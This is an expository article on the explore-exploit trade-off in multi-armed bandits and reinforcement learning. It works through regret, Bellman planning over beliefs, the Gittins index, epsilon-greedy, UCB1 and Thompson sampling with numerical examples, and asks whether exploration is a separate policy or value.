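# The explore-exploit trade-off, and whether open-ended exploration is a separate policy

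## What exploring, exploiting and a separate policy mean

The explore-exploit trade-off is a problem in decision theory, statistics and reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward). It arises whenever an agent must choose repeatedly without knowing how much reward each option gives. The agent can exploit by choosing the action with the highest expected reward, given what it knows. Or it can explore by choosing another action, or by choosing an action partly to learn from it. Exploring usually means giving up some reward now, but it may lead to more later. A doctor with two treatments for the same disease faces this trade-off with each new patient, as does a company deciding which version of a web page to show its next visitor.

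In both examples, exploration serves a task. The doctor, for instance, tries the less familiar drug so that later patients do better. Open-ended exploration has no fixed task and goes wherever there is something new or learnable. Whether it is a separate policy, or already part of any good plan for gaining reward, depends a good deal on what "policy" and "separate" mean.

### Bandits, policies and regret

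A reward is a number the agent receives after an action, and the agent's task is to make the total large. The agent's history is the list of everything it has done and observed so far. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every possible history. Because the rule can depend on the whole history, a single policy can include any number of changes in behavior, as in "pull the left lever until it fails three times, then try the right one."

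The simplest setting for the trade-off is the bandit, a repeated choice among actions, called arms, each of which gives a random reward from an unknown distribution. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. The horizon is the number of choices remaining.

The problem goes back to William R. Thompson, of the pathology department at Yale. In *On the Likelihood That One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another* (1933), he saw no objection to using data, "however meagre", to guide an action that must be taken before more data can be collected. According to *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012), he was motivated by clinical trials, where someone must choose one of several treatments for the next patient.

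The modern formulation comes from the statistician Herbert Robbins. In a memoir of him, Lai and Siegmund (2024) count it among the research areas he created in the early 1950s. In *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, Robbins (1952) imagined two coins of unknown bias and a player who gets $1 for each head and wants to maximize the expected total over n tosses. The player doesn't have to estimate the biases or test whether they differ, so knowledge of the coins is useful only for getting more heads later.

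Robbins had no optimal solution, so he compared a few rules. A player who picks a coin at random and sticks to it can lose an average of 50 cents a toss compared with one who knows which coin is better. The worst case is one coin that always lands heads and another that never does. Keeping the same coin after a head and switching after a tail reduces the long-run loss to at most 17.2 cents a toss. The worst case for this rule is one coin that never lands heads and another that does so about 59% of the time, because every tail from the better coin sends the player back to the useless one. Robbins then gave a rule whose average loss per toss shrinks to zero for any pair of coins. It reserves certain tosses for each coin in advance, less and less often as the game goes on, and plays the coin with the better record on all other tosses. The reserved tosses are pure exploration because the rule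 makes them regardless of the record.

Robbins's "loss due to ignorance" survives in the theory as regret. Cumulative regret is the expected reward lost, over all rounds, by not always playing the best arm. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call this version pseudo-regret, to keep it apart from a comparison with whichever arm happened to have the luckiest run. It has a convenient form:

R(n) = Δ₁·E[T₁(n)] + Δ₂·E[T₂(n)] + … + Δₖ·E[Tₖ(n)]

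Here Δᵢ is the best arm's average payout minus arm i's, and E[Tᵢ(n)] is the expected number of times the agent pulls arm i in n rounds. If one arm pays 0.8 on average and another 0.6, then fifty pulls of the worse arm add 50 × 0.2 = 10 units of regret. Regret stops growing once the agent finds the best arm and stays with it, but grows by the same amount every round if the agent settles on a worse arm.

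When a problem has no last round, the plain sum of rewards may be infinite. The usual remedy is to discount later rewards, so that a reward k rounds from now counts only γᵏ as much as one now, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. A reward of 1 in every round then adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. An agent with that discount looks roughly a hundred rounds ahead. The horizon and the discount both matter here because what an agent learns today can only increase its reward in rounds that still count.

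In a bandit, the agent's choices don't change its later options, but in a Markov decision process they can. Each action brings a reward and moves the agent from its current state to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. For example, a robot that collects empty cans finds more by searching than by waiting, but searching drains its battery, and with a flat battery it collects nothing until somebody rescues it. Exploration is harder in a Markov decision process because the agent may have to pass through many unrewarding states before it reaches the one it could learn from. A bandit is the special case with a single state. It can also be treated as a larger process in which the agent's belief state (its probability distribution over how the world may be) is part of the state. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe the Bayesian bandit this way, with each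 pull yielding a reward and moving the agent from one belief state to the next.

### Two arms, one of them unknown

A small variation on Robbins's coins shows the difficulty. Arm A pays 1 with a known chance of 0.6 and otherwise pays nothing. Arm B also pays 1 or nothing, but its chance of paying is unknown, and at the start every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

The expected payout of B on the first pull is 0.5, the average of all those values. A pure exploiter compares 0.5 with 0.6 and pulls A. Whatever A pays, the agent learns nothing about B, so its belief state doesn't change and it pulls A again. It does this for the whole game and never tries B.

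The exploiter is right that A is the better bet on any one round. But B has a 40% probability of being the better arm, and if it is, its chance of paying averages 0.8. Someone who knew B's true chance beforehand would earn an average of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68 a round. The exploiter earns 0.6, so it loses 0.08 a round on average, or 80 over a thousand rounds. When B is in fact better, the average loss over a thousand rounds is 200, and the exploiter never finds out. If enough rounds remain, the plan with the highest expected total starts by trying B.

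A single pull in such a game can be both exploration and exploitation. Suppose B has done well in a few trials and now looks better than A. Pulling B again is exploitation, but the agent also learns more about B from the result. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi say that the key to a good strategy is, in a certain sense, to explore and exploit at the same time.

### Four meanings of "separate"

Imagine that an engineer builds an explorer and an exploiter as two distinct programs and adds a switch that decides which of them acts. This looks like two policies. But for any history h the whole arrangement still gives a probability for each action a, namely

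π(a | h) = w(h)·π_explore(a | h) + (1 − w(h))·π_exploit(a | h),

where w(h) is the probability, given that history, that the explorer is in charge. The switch may be as elaborate as the engineer likes. It may flip a hidden coin and leave the explorer in charge for the next ten rounds, and the formula still holds. By the definition above, the arrangement is one policy.

A single policy can also be described as two. Take the rule "pull B ten times, then keep whichever arm now has the higher expected payout". An explorer followed by an exploiter would make exactly the same pulls, so the two descriptions can't be distinguished by behaviour. Counting policies therefore can't show whether exploration is separate. To have any content, the claim that it is separate must be about what the agent maximises, how it acquired its behaviour, how the work is divided, or whether exploring continues after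 it stops being useful. These are four different claims, and people who argue about "a separate exploration policy" can easily have different ones in mind.

Exploration may have a separate objective, where the agent values information for its own sake as well as the reward that defines the task. Suppose a designer adds a bonus of 0.15 to each pull of B while B's chance of reward remains uncertain. B now scores 0.65 against A's 0.6, so even an agent that considers only the current round will pull B. The bonus can be based on a measure of novelty, surprise or learning.

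Two policies can be trained separately, each with its own adjustable parameters and its own learning signal. For instance, one network might be rewarded for reaching unfamiliar states and another for doing the task. The task network can also learn from the experience that the exploring network gathers, which is called off-policy learning. A designer who cares only about the task may still find two networks easier to train than one. Saying that the policies are separate in this sense is a claim about how the agent was built, and the one-policy formula has no bearing on it.

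Exploration may instead be separated from exploitation by time or by person. A hospital that runs a trial on its first hundred patients and then gives everyone the better drug has a separate exploration phase. If ten gamblers share their winnings and results, and one tries B while nine stay with A, the group has a separate explorer. Neither case needs a second objective, because the hospital is trying to cure patients throughout and all ten gamblers want the largest shared winnings. So a separate phase or explorer, though the easiest kind of separation to see, is weak evidence for any deeper kind.

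Finally, exploration may have a separate terminal value. Something has instrumental value for an agent if the agent wants it for what it leads to, and terminal value if the agent wants it for its own sake. An agent for which information has terminal value keeps seeking it even when learning no longer increases its reward. This is a stronger condition than having a separate objective, because a separate objective can be temporary. The designer with the 0.15 bonus might reduce the bonus to zero over the first thousand rounds. The agent would have a separate objective during those rounds, but afterwards it would be an ordinary reward-seeker, and the bonus would have been only a way to make it explore early on.

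### A test for persistence

The value of information is how much an agent can expect its later reward to increase because of what it learns from an action. An agent that explores only for reward has no other reason to explore, so it should stop when this value falls to zero. One test of whether an agent explores only for reward is whether it stops exploring when information can no longer raise its reward.

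The test needs a situation in which the agent still has something to learn but learning it cannot increase its reward. If an agent stops exploring because it already knows everything, that doesn't show whether it values information for its own sake. The last round of the two-arm game is one suitable case. If the agent has never tried B, it would learn something by pulling it, but it has no later round in which to use what it learns, so an agent that wants only reward takes A. A change to the example gives a second case, which doesn't depend on how many rounds are left. Suppose B's chance of giving a reward lies anywhere between 0 and 0.5. The agent doesn't know the exact chance, but nothing it could learn would make B the better arm, so a pure reward-seeker never pulls B, however long the game is. An agent with a terminal value for information may well pull B, giving up an expected reward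 of 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35 on the first pull, and may keep giving up reward until it has little left to learn about B.

Exploration that never stops can still serve reward if the world keeps changing, because old knowledge goes out of date and checking again may improve later choices. Robbins's reserved tosses also never stop, but in an endless game a run of bad luck may have given the better coin a poor record, and another toss can correct it. In neither case has the value of information reached zero, so the test's condition is not met. That value has to be calculated from the agent's own beliefs, because an agent that wrongly expects another thousand rounds will explore on the last one, and its reasons may be entirely instrumental.

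An agent can also keep exploring without any interest in information. A program that always picks an arm at random one time in ten will pull B, the clearly worse arm, as often after ten thousand pulls as after ten, because its random choices don't depend on what remains unknown. Before concluding that an agent has a terminal value for information, we would want to see it keep exploring after exploration stops increasing its reward, and also move on from an arm once it has nothing more to learn there.

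## How one reward-maximising plan already includes exploration

An agent whose only goal is reward can still have good reason to explore. This is the strongest argument against a separate exploration policy, and it depends on treating the agent's beliefs as part of its situation. A reward-maximising plan that takes those beliefs into account will try unfamiliar actions when they are expected to increase total reward and stop when they aren't, with no instruction to explore.

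### Planning over beliefs

Just as a chess player judges a move by the position it leads to, an agent in a bandit can judge a pull by the beliefs it leads to, because better beliefs allow better choices later. In the earlier game, arm A pays 1 with a known chance of 0.6, while B's chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The agent's belief state is B's record of successes and failures. After s successes and f failures, B's expected payout is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), which is 1/2 for an untried B, 2/3 after one success and 1/3 after one failure.

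Let Vₙ(b) be the highest expected total reward the agent can get when it has n pulls left and its belief state is b. This quantity obeys an equation named after the American mathematician Richard Bellman:

Vₙ(b) = max over arms a of { r(b, a) + E[Vₙ₋₁(b′)] }, with V₀ = 0

Here r(b, a) is the expected payout of arm a on this pull, and b′ is the belief state after the agent sees the result. The average E runs over the possible results, each weighted by the probability the agent now gives it. Adding and subtracting Vₙ₋₁(b) turns the expression in braces into

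r(b, a) + Vₙ₋₁(b) + ( E[Vₙ₋₁(b′)] − Vₙ₋₁(b) )

The middle term is the same for every arm, so it can't affect the choice. The last term is the value of information, the average gain in later reward from seeing the result. The agent therefore picks the arm with the largest sum of immediate payout and value of information. The value of information acts as a bonus for exploring, without anything being added to the reward. This value is never negative, since an agent can always ignore what it learns, and it is zero on the last pull.

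Control engineers call this idea dual control. The term comes from the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum, who pointed out around 1960 that a controller's signals both steer a system and reveal how it responds.

The same construction works in a Markov decision process whose rules the agent doesn't know. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes Duff's 2002 version, the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. Each of its states, called hyperstates, combines the agent's ordinary state with its belief state. For the can-collecting robot, a hyperstate would include its battery level and its beliefs about how fast searching drains the battery. As the robot learns, the best policy chooses different actions at the same battery level. But *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling* (2019) points out that this adaptive behaviour depends only on the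 current hyperstate, so one fixed rule applies both during learning and afterwards.

*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a racing driver who wants only fast times on a track of unknown slipperiness. The best plan begins with driving and braking a few times to find out how slippery the track is, although this makes the first attempt slower. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) states that an agent that acts greedily in the enlarged process acts optimally in the original one, given its prior (the beliefs it started with). So an action that looks like exploration in the original problem can be ordinary reward-seeking in the enlarged one.

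### The two-arm game, worked backwards

Backward induction solves the two-arm game exactly by starting from the last pull and working back to the first. With one pull left, the agent takes whichever arm has the higher expected payout. If it has never tried B, it takes A and expects 0.6.

Now suppose the agent has three pulls left and begins with B. Half the time B fails. Its expected payout drops to 1/3, and the agent does best to take A twice, for 1.2. The other half of the time B pays, its expected payout rises to 2/3, and the agent should pull it again. A second success would raise B to 3/4, so the agent would stay with it for the last pull. A failure would bring B back to 1/2, so the agent would finish with A. The two pulls after a first success are therefore worth

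2/3 × (1 + 3/4) + 1/3 × 0.6 = 1.367

and the whole plan is worth

1/2 × (1 + 1.367) + 1/2 × 1.2 = 1.783.

Three pulls of A are worth 1.8, so the agent never tries B.

With four pulls left, a first failure of B leaves three pulls, and A is worth 1.8 over those three. (Giving B another try would lower this to 1.533.) After a first success, the agent pulls B again. If B succeeds a second time, the last two pulls are worth 3/4 × (1 + 4/5) + 1/4 × 0.6 = 1.5, and if it fails they are worth 1.2. So the three pulls after a first success are worth 2/3 × (1 + 1.5) + 1/3 × 1.2 = 2.067. Starting with B is now worth

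1/2 × (1 + 2.067) + 1/2 × 1.8 = 2.433,

which beats the 2.4 from four pulls of A.

| Pulls left | B first | A throughout | Value of information from trying B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.133 | 1.200 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 1.783 | 1.800 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 2.433 | 2.400 | 0.133 |

Trying B always lowers the immediate payout by 0.1, from 0.6 to 0.5. What the agent learns grows in value with the number of later pulls, and with four pulls left it is worth more than 0.1.

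Of this value, 0.033 comes from being able to drop B if it fails later. If the agent instead had to commit to one arm after the first result, a success would be worth an extra 3 × (2/3 − 0.6) = 0.2. A success happens half the time, so the test would add 0.1 on average, which only offsets the reward given up by running it.

An optimal plan for four pulls is to keep pulling B until it fails, then take A for the rest of the game. The agent maximises the same sum throughout. It behaves as a pure reward-seeker should on the persistence test, choosing B on the last pull only if B's record so far makes it at least as good a bet as A.

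### The Gittins index

With many unknown arms, this calculation becomes unmanageable. The belief state must include every arm's record, and a hundred pulls spread over ten arms can produce about 5 × 10²¹ different sets of records. Scully and Terenin (2025) repeat a story in *The Gittins Index* about a well-known researcher who was asked what he would say if told that someone had solved the bandit problem. He replied that it was not the sort of problem that can be solved.

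John Gittins and D. M. Jones had solved an important version of it by 1974. Their method deals with each arm on its own by comparing it with a sure payment. Imagine an agent that can either take a fixed amount every round or pull the arm at least once, with the right to switch to the fixed amount for good whenever it likes. The arm's Gittins index is the fixed amount at which the two options are equally good. Chakravorty and Mahajan (2014), in *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation*, give the equivalent formula:

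G(b) = max over τ of E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(τ−1)·r_(τ−1)] / E[1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−1)]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the arm's successive payouts, γ is the discount, and τ is a rule for when to quit, after at least one pull. The index is the highest average payout per discounted pull that the agent can get from the arm by choosing when to quit. According to the index theorem, an agent that always pulls the arm with the highest index maximises its expected discounted reward.

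Scully and Terenin illustrate the method with a search problem called Pandora's box. The agent already has an offer of 10 and may pay 1 to open either of two boxes, keeping only the best prize at the end. The first box holds 14 with probability 1/2 and otherwise nothing. The second holds 18 with probability 1/5 and otherwise nothing. If the agent could open only one box, it should choose the first, for an expected gain of 1 against 0.6. When it can open both, it should start with the second, which gives an expected 11.4 after fees, against 11.3 if it starts with the first. The index gives this same order. A box's index is the sure offer at which opening it stops being worthwhile, which is 12 for the first box and 13 for the second. Looking only one step ahead undervalues the second box because it ignores the agent's option to open the first afterwards.

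*Bandit theory, part I* (Bubeck, 2016) presents Weber's short 1992 proof of the theorem. Imagine a casino that charges for each pull, starting each arm at the highest charge a player would accept, which is the arm's index. If the index later falls below the charge, the casino cuts the charge to match, but it never raises a charge. On average, then, no player can win more than they pay. Since the charges on each arm only fall, a player pays the largest discounted total by always choosing the arm with the highest current charge. The index rule does this and also breaks even on average, so it collects as much reward as any strategy could.

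The theorem requires the arms to be independent, so that the agent learns nothing about one arm by pulling another. Only the arm the agent pulls may change, and the payout must depend on that arm alone. Discounting must be geometric, with the same γ in every round. A fixed last round breaks these conditions, because every pull of A leaves fewer pulls in which to use what the agent might learn from B, so the four-pull game needed backward induction.

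When the conditions hold, using indices greatly reduces the computation. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) notes that a single table of indices is enough for a trial with any number of treatments. The table has 5,151 entries for records of up to a hundred pulls.

Katehakis and Derman (1985), in *Computing Optimal Sequential Allocation Rules In Clinical Trials*, published such tables for treatments that either succeed or fail. They give each index as a total over an endless game, so multiplying by 1 − γ converts it to an amount per pull. These are some of the converted values for an arm that started out like B:

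| Record | Expected payout | Index, γ = 0.5 | Index, γ = 0.75 | Index, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| untried | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 1 success | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 1 failure | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 4 successes, 4 failures | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| 49 successes, 49 failures | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

An agent that discounts at 0.5 never tries B, because B's index of 0.56 is less than A's 0.6. At 0.75, B is just worth trying, and at 0.9 it clearly is. Gittins and Wang (1992), in *The Learning Component of Dynamic Allocation Indices*, call the difference between an arm's index and its expected payout the learning component. At a discount of 0.9, the learning component is 0.20 for an untried B. After 98 pulls split evenly between success and failure, it is only 0.01 because the agent has less left to learn about B, although the expected payout is the same.

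### Giving up on the better arm

At a discount of 0.9, the agent begins with B. If the first pull fails, B's index falls to 0.50, so the agent moves to A. Because it already knows A's chance, pulling A changes neither index, and the agent never returns to B, even if B's true chance is 0.9. An arm that good fails on its first pull one time in ten. Averaged over all values of B's chance above 0.6, the first pull fails one time in five.

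Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, applied the bandit to a firm that doesn't know how demand depends on price. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* explains that such a firm should experiment with prices, but that the best policy may leave it with incomplete knowledge of demand because experiments cost money. Economists call this incomplete learning. Two firms with the same initial beliefs and the same demand could therefore settle permanently on different prices just because their first few customers behaved differently. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, attributed incomplete learning in a more general bandit to the discounting of future rewards.

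The agent is right to give up on B given what it knows, even though B's true chance of a reward is 0.9 and choosing A loses an average of 0.3 a round. After one failure, the agent gives B a 16% chance of being better than A, and a second pull of B would lower its expected reward that round by 0.6 − 0.333 = 0.267. Even if that pull could reveal B's true chance exactly, which is far more than a single pull can do, the knowledge would be worth less than this loss: an average of 0.021 a round, or 0.19 over all later rounds at a discount of 0.9.

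A more patient agent would give B another chance. With a discount factor of 0.99, one plan that beats an immediate return to A is to pull B up to three more times, go back to A at the first failure, and stay with B for good after three successes. The extra pulls reduce the expected payout by about 0.30, while the one-in-ten chance of three successes adds about 0.65. Greater patience makes the agent less likely to abandon a good arm, though discounting always leaves some risk of it.

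So some complaints about incomplete learning are complaints about the discount. A hospital that used a discount factor of 0.9 per patient would give the fiftieth patient less than 1% of the first patient's weight, which few people would defend. It could correct this by giving later patients more weight, without needing to value knowledge for its own sake.

The prior matters as much as the discount. If the agent had started with beliefs equivalent to one earlier success of B, the first real failure would have left B's index at 0.63, and the agent would have kept trying B. If it had started with the equivalent of four successes and four failures, B's index would have been 0.57 and the agent would never have tried it. An agent that wrongly rules out any chance of success above 0.5 will never try B, however patient it is, and so will never discover its mistake. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues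 (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, list the use of prior knowledge among the main attractions of the Bayesian approach, but a plan that is optimal under one prior may do badly when that prior is wrong.

One reason Bubeck gives for going beyond the Gittins index is that machine learning needs guarantees that hold for misspecified priors. Robbins's reserved tosses provide such a guarantee, because they work for any pair of coins. A designer who doubts the agent's prior may sensibly add exploration that would be wasteful if the prior were right. The purpose of this extra rule is still to earn reward, because it protects the agent against its own mistaken beliefs.

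### Where exact planning breaks down

The index theorem fails when pulling one arm can teach the agent about another. Suppose a third arm, C, never pays anything but reveals B's exact chance of paying out when pulled. C's index is zero because the index values each arm separately, so the index rule never chooses C. But one pull of C raises the expected payout of every later round from 0.6 to 0.68, and for a sufficiently patient agent, starting with C is better than any plan that never pulls it. The full Bellman equation accounts for this because it assigns a higher value to the agent's beliefs after pulling C. An agent that cares only about reward may therefore choose an action that cannot pay anything, purely for the information.

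Real problems often have this structure. In *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II*, Francetich and Kreps (2023) consider an agent that repeatedly chooses a subset from a larger set, such as a team from a pool of candidates. Seeing one candidate at work may tell the agent something about others with similar qualifications, and teams that share a member are not independent arms, so the index solution doesn't apply. Francetich and Kreps regard the problem as unsolvable, even numerically, for sets as small as four elements, except in special cases. They expect real decision-makers to use rules of thumb.

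A further difficulty is that some choices in general Markov decision processes are irrevocable. A robot that explores the basement uses battery power it could have spent in the attic, and it may not be able to get back. Its options affect one another, so it can't calculate the value of each one separately. Scully and Terenin call the theorem "rather fragile" for such reasons, but they also describe problems where index rules are no longer optimal but still perform very well.

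Without the theorem, the agent has to plan over hyperstates, and their number grows exponentially with the number of steps it looks ahead. With four actions and ten possible results for each, there are about 10¹⁶ histories after ten steps. An exact solution exists in principle, but computers can find it only for small problems.

The argument proves that an ideal planner needs no separate wish to explore, but nobody can build that planner for most problems, which limits what the argument can show about real agents. Practical programs use substitutes that need less computation, such as upper confidence bounds, which favour actions whose payout might plausibly be high, and Thompson sampling, which acts on a random draw from the agent's beliefs. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds* (2019) shows that, for very patient agents and one standard type of arm, upper confidence bounds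 come close to the index. An exploration bonus in a program's code may therefore approximate a value of information that its designer couldn't calculate.

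## Simple rules that add exploration to a reward-seeking agent

Most practical programs start with an agent that always picks the arm with the best record so far, and add something that makes it explore. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) shows why the addition is necessary, using a simulation of three arms that pay 1 with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If the 0.7 arm happens to pay on its first two pulls, an agent that never explores can stay with it forever, because its estimate for each untried arm is only 0.5.

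Two arms are enough to compare the usual exploration rules. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.5, and the agent knows neither probability. The gap between them, Δ, is 0.1, so each pull of the worse arm adds 0.1 to the cumulative regret. T is the total number of rounds.

### Epsilon-greedy

An epsilon-greedy agent keeps a running average of each arm's payouts. In every round, it picks an arm at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the arm with the highest average. It explores only through these random picks, and it never stops. If ε is 0.1 and there are two arms, half of the random picks land on the worse arm, so the agent pulls that arm in at least 5% of rounds on average. If the arms' average payouts differ by 0.1, the agent loses an average of at least 0.005 per round, or 5,000 over a million rounds, however accurate its estimates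 become.

The obvious fix is to lower ε over time. In *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) proved that regret grows only with the logarithm of T if ε in round t is cK/(d²t), where K is the number of arms, c is a constant somewhat above 5, and d is a number no larger than the gap between the best arm and the next best. For the two arms above, ε is roughly 1,000/t. The agent acts at random for about the first thousand rounds, then explores less often, in about one round in ten by round 10,000 and one in a thousand by round one million. But the designer must already know a lower bound on the gap to set d.

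Auer and colleagues also tested the rules on seven bandits with two or ten arms, for 100,000 pulls at a time. The decaying version of epsilon-greedy nearly always did best when optimally tuned. This tuning relied on prior knowledge of the arms, because they set d to the true gap and searched for a good c separately for each bandit. Performance fell quickly when c was wrong. The rule also did worse on two of the ten-armed bandits, because it spreads its random picks evenly over all the arms, including the worst ones.

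### Explore-then-commit

In a two-armed bandit, an explore-then-commit agent pulls each arm m times and then pulls only the arm with the higher average reward. It explores because it follows a fixed schedule, and it stops exploring permanently after 2m pulls.

Its regret has two parts. During the trial it pulls the worse arm m times, which costs mΔ. Afterwards, it loses Δ in each of the remaining T − 2m rounds if it has committed to the wrong arm. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far averages stray from their true values, puts the probability of that mistake at no more than e^(−mΔ²) when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Therefore

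R(T) ≤ mΔ + (T − 2m)Δ·e^(−mΔ²) ≤ mΔ + TΔ·e^(−mΔ²).

One more pull of each arm adds Δ to the first term of the last expression and takes about TΔ³·e^(−mΔ²) off the second. The two changes balance when

m = ln(TΔ²)/Δ²,

which gives a regret of at most (ln(TΔ²) + 1)/Δ, as long as TΔ² is greater than 1. The best trial length therefore depends on Δ, which the agent doesn't know. The table shows what happens over 10,000 rounds if a designer guesses that the gap is 0.2 and sets m to 150.

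| True gap | Best m | Regret bound with best m | Regret bound with m = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 46 | 21 | 60 |
| 0.2 | 150 | 35 | 35 |
| 0.1 | 461 | 56 | 238 |
| 0.05 | 1,288 | 84 | 351 |

If the true gap is larger than the guess, the trial goes on too long. If it is smaller, the agent often commits to the wrong arm, which adds far more regret than a long trial does. These figures are upper bounds, and the actual averages are lower. When the arms' reward probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5, the best trial length is about 280 pulls of each arm, and the expected regret is about 36.

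Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, call trials of a fixed length "hopeless" when the gap Δ between the arms' mean rewards is unknown. An agent can do better by continuing the trial until the difference is clear, but they proved that committing still increases regret. For two arms with normally distributed rewards of variance 1, regret grows like 4 ln T/Δ under the best rule that commits, and like 2 ln T/Δ under the best rules that may switch arms at any time. An agent that has committed cannot switch back if the arm that looked better during the trial turns out to be worse.

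Many companies use an explore-then-commit method to choose between two versions of a web page. They test both on equal numbers of visitors, then show everyone the winner. *Double Explore-then-Commit* (2020) describes a compromise in which the agent provisionally commits to one option, measures it more accurately while using it, and then tries the others again before making its final choice.

### Upper confidence bounds

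Upper confidence bound rules have no separate trial phase. The best-known version, UCB1, comes from Auer and colleagues. The agent pulls every arm once and from then on takes the arm with the highest value of

x̄ᵢ + √(2 ln t / nᵢ),

where x̄ᵢ is arm i's average payout so far, nᵢ is the number of times the agent has pulled it, and t is the number of pulls of all arms together. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty, which is large for an arm with few pulls and shrinks as the agent learns about it. Its size comes from Hoeffding's inequality: after any given number of pulls, the chance that an arm's true average lies above its score is at most 1/t⁴.

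Suppose that after 1,000 rounds the agent has pulled the better arm 800 times, with an average of 0.6, and the worse arm 200 times, with an average of 0.5. The bonuses are 0.13 and 0.26, so the scores are 0.73 and 0.76, and the agent pulls the worse arm. If that arm keeps averaging 0.5, its score drops below the other's after about sixty more pulls. But ln t keeps rising while an arm is idle, so the arm's bonus slowly grows until the agent pulls it again. UCB1 therefore never stops exploring, though it pulls the worse arm less and less often.

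A short proof bounds the agent's regret. The agent can pull a worse arm only if the best arm's observed average is unusually low, the worse arm's observed average is unusually high, or the worse arm's bonus is still more than half the gap. The first two cases are so improbable that together they account for only a few pulls, however long the agent runs. The bonus falls to half the gap once the agent has pulled the arm 8 ln T/Δ² times, so regret from that arm is at most about 8 ln T/Δ. The agent needs no prior and doesn't need to know the horizon or the gap.

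The guarantee is loose, however. For our two arms, it limits the loss to 80 ln T, and for about the first 7,000 rounds that is more than the agent would lose by pulling the worse arm every time.

### Why exploration thins out but never ends

Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that no rule can do much better than logarithmic regret on every bandit. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi present the result for arms that pay 1 or nothing. It covers any rule whose pulls of worse arms grow more slowly than every power of T, whatever the arms' true chances. For such a rule, as T grows, regret is at least about

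ln T × the sum, over all worse arms, of Δᵢ / kl(μᵢ, μ*),

where μᵢ is arm i's chance of paying and μ* is the best arm's. The function kl is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which measures how quickly the results from an arm with chance p build up evidence that its chance isn't q. For our two arms,

kl(0.5, 0.6) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) = −0.0912 + 0.1116 = 0.0204.

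Dividing the gap of 0.1 by 0.0204 gives 4.9, so regret must grow at least as fast as 4.9 ln T. The agent must pull the worse arm about 49 ln T times, or about 340 times in a thousand rounds and 680 times in a million.

The reason is that the agent has to rule out the possibility that the arm that looks worse actually pays slightly more than 0.6, and it can only do this by pulling that arm. After k pulls, the chance that the evidence still misleads the agent is roughly e^(−0.0204k). If the agent is misled for good, its loss grows in proportion to T, so it can accept only about a 1/T chance of error. Setting e^(−0.0204k) equal to 1/T gives k = 49 ln T.

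If the game has no known end, the agent must spread these pulls out. A total of 49 ln t pulls by round t means a rate of about 49/t, which is roughly one pull in 20 near round 1,000 and one in 20,000 near round one million. An agent that knows T can do all its exploring early, as in explore-then-commit, but it needs a longer trial when T is larger. KL-UCB is a refinement of UCB1 that builds its bonus from the same divergence, and Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that it comes as close to the Lai-Robbins rate as the designer likes.

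With a discount of 0.9, the Bayesian planner of the previous section permanently stopped choosing arm B after one failure, even though B might have been the better arm. This is consistent with the Lai-Robbins result, which is about rules that do well in every world when distant rounds count as much as the present one. The planner maximises an average over its prior and gives distant rounds little weight, so its optimal policy can settle permanently on the worse arm in some worlds.

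Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, give an example in which the planner and the other rules behave differently. One arm gives a reward with probability 1/2, and the agent knows this. The other gives a reward with probability either 3/4 or 1/4, and the agent doesn't know which. Suppose the agent's choice depends only on its current beliefs, not on chance or the time step. If it ever picks the known arm, it learns nothing and so picks that arm forever. If it would pick the unknown arm whatever it believed, it would keep picking that arm even when it was the worse one. Either way, there is some starting belief from which its regret grows in proportion to T.

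The discounted planner is an agent of this kind, because its Gittins indices depend only on its beliefs. UCB1 avoids the trap because its bonus for an option grows while that option goes unchosen, and epsilon-greedy avoids it by sometimes choosing at random.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson's 1933 proposal for choosing between treatments also uses randomness, but bases it on the agent's beliefs. As *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling with Infinite Action Spaces* (2025) describes it, the agent draws one possible state of the world at random from its current beliefs, takes the action that would be best if that state were the true one, then observes the reward and updates its beliefs. It therefore picks each action with the probability it assigns to that action being the best.

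In the earlier game, where A has a known 0.6 chance of success, the Thompson agent gives the untried B a 40% probability of being better, so it tries B first 40% of the time. If B fails, that probability falls to 16%, and after a second failure to 6.4%. The discounted planner had already given up on B by then, but the Thompson agent may still try it in any round. After ten straight failures, the chance of that is about 1 in 24,000 per round. Exploration fades as the agent becomes surer which arm is best, but it stops only if the agent rules out every other arm.

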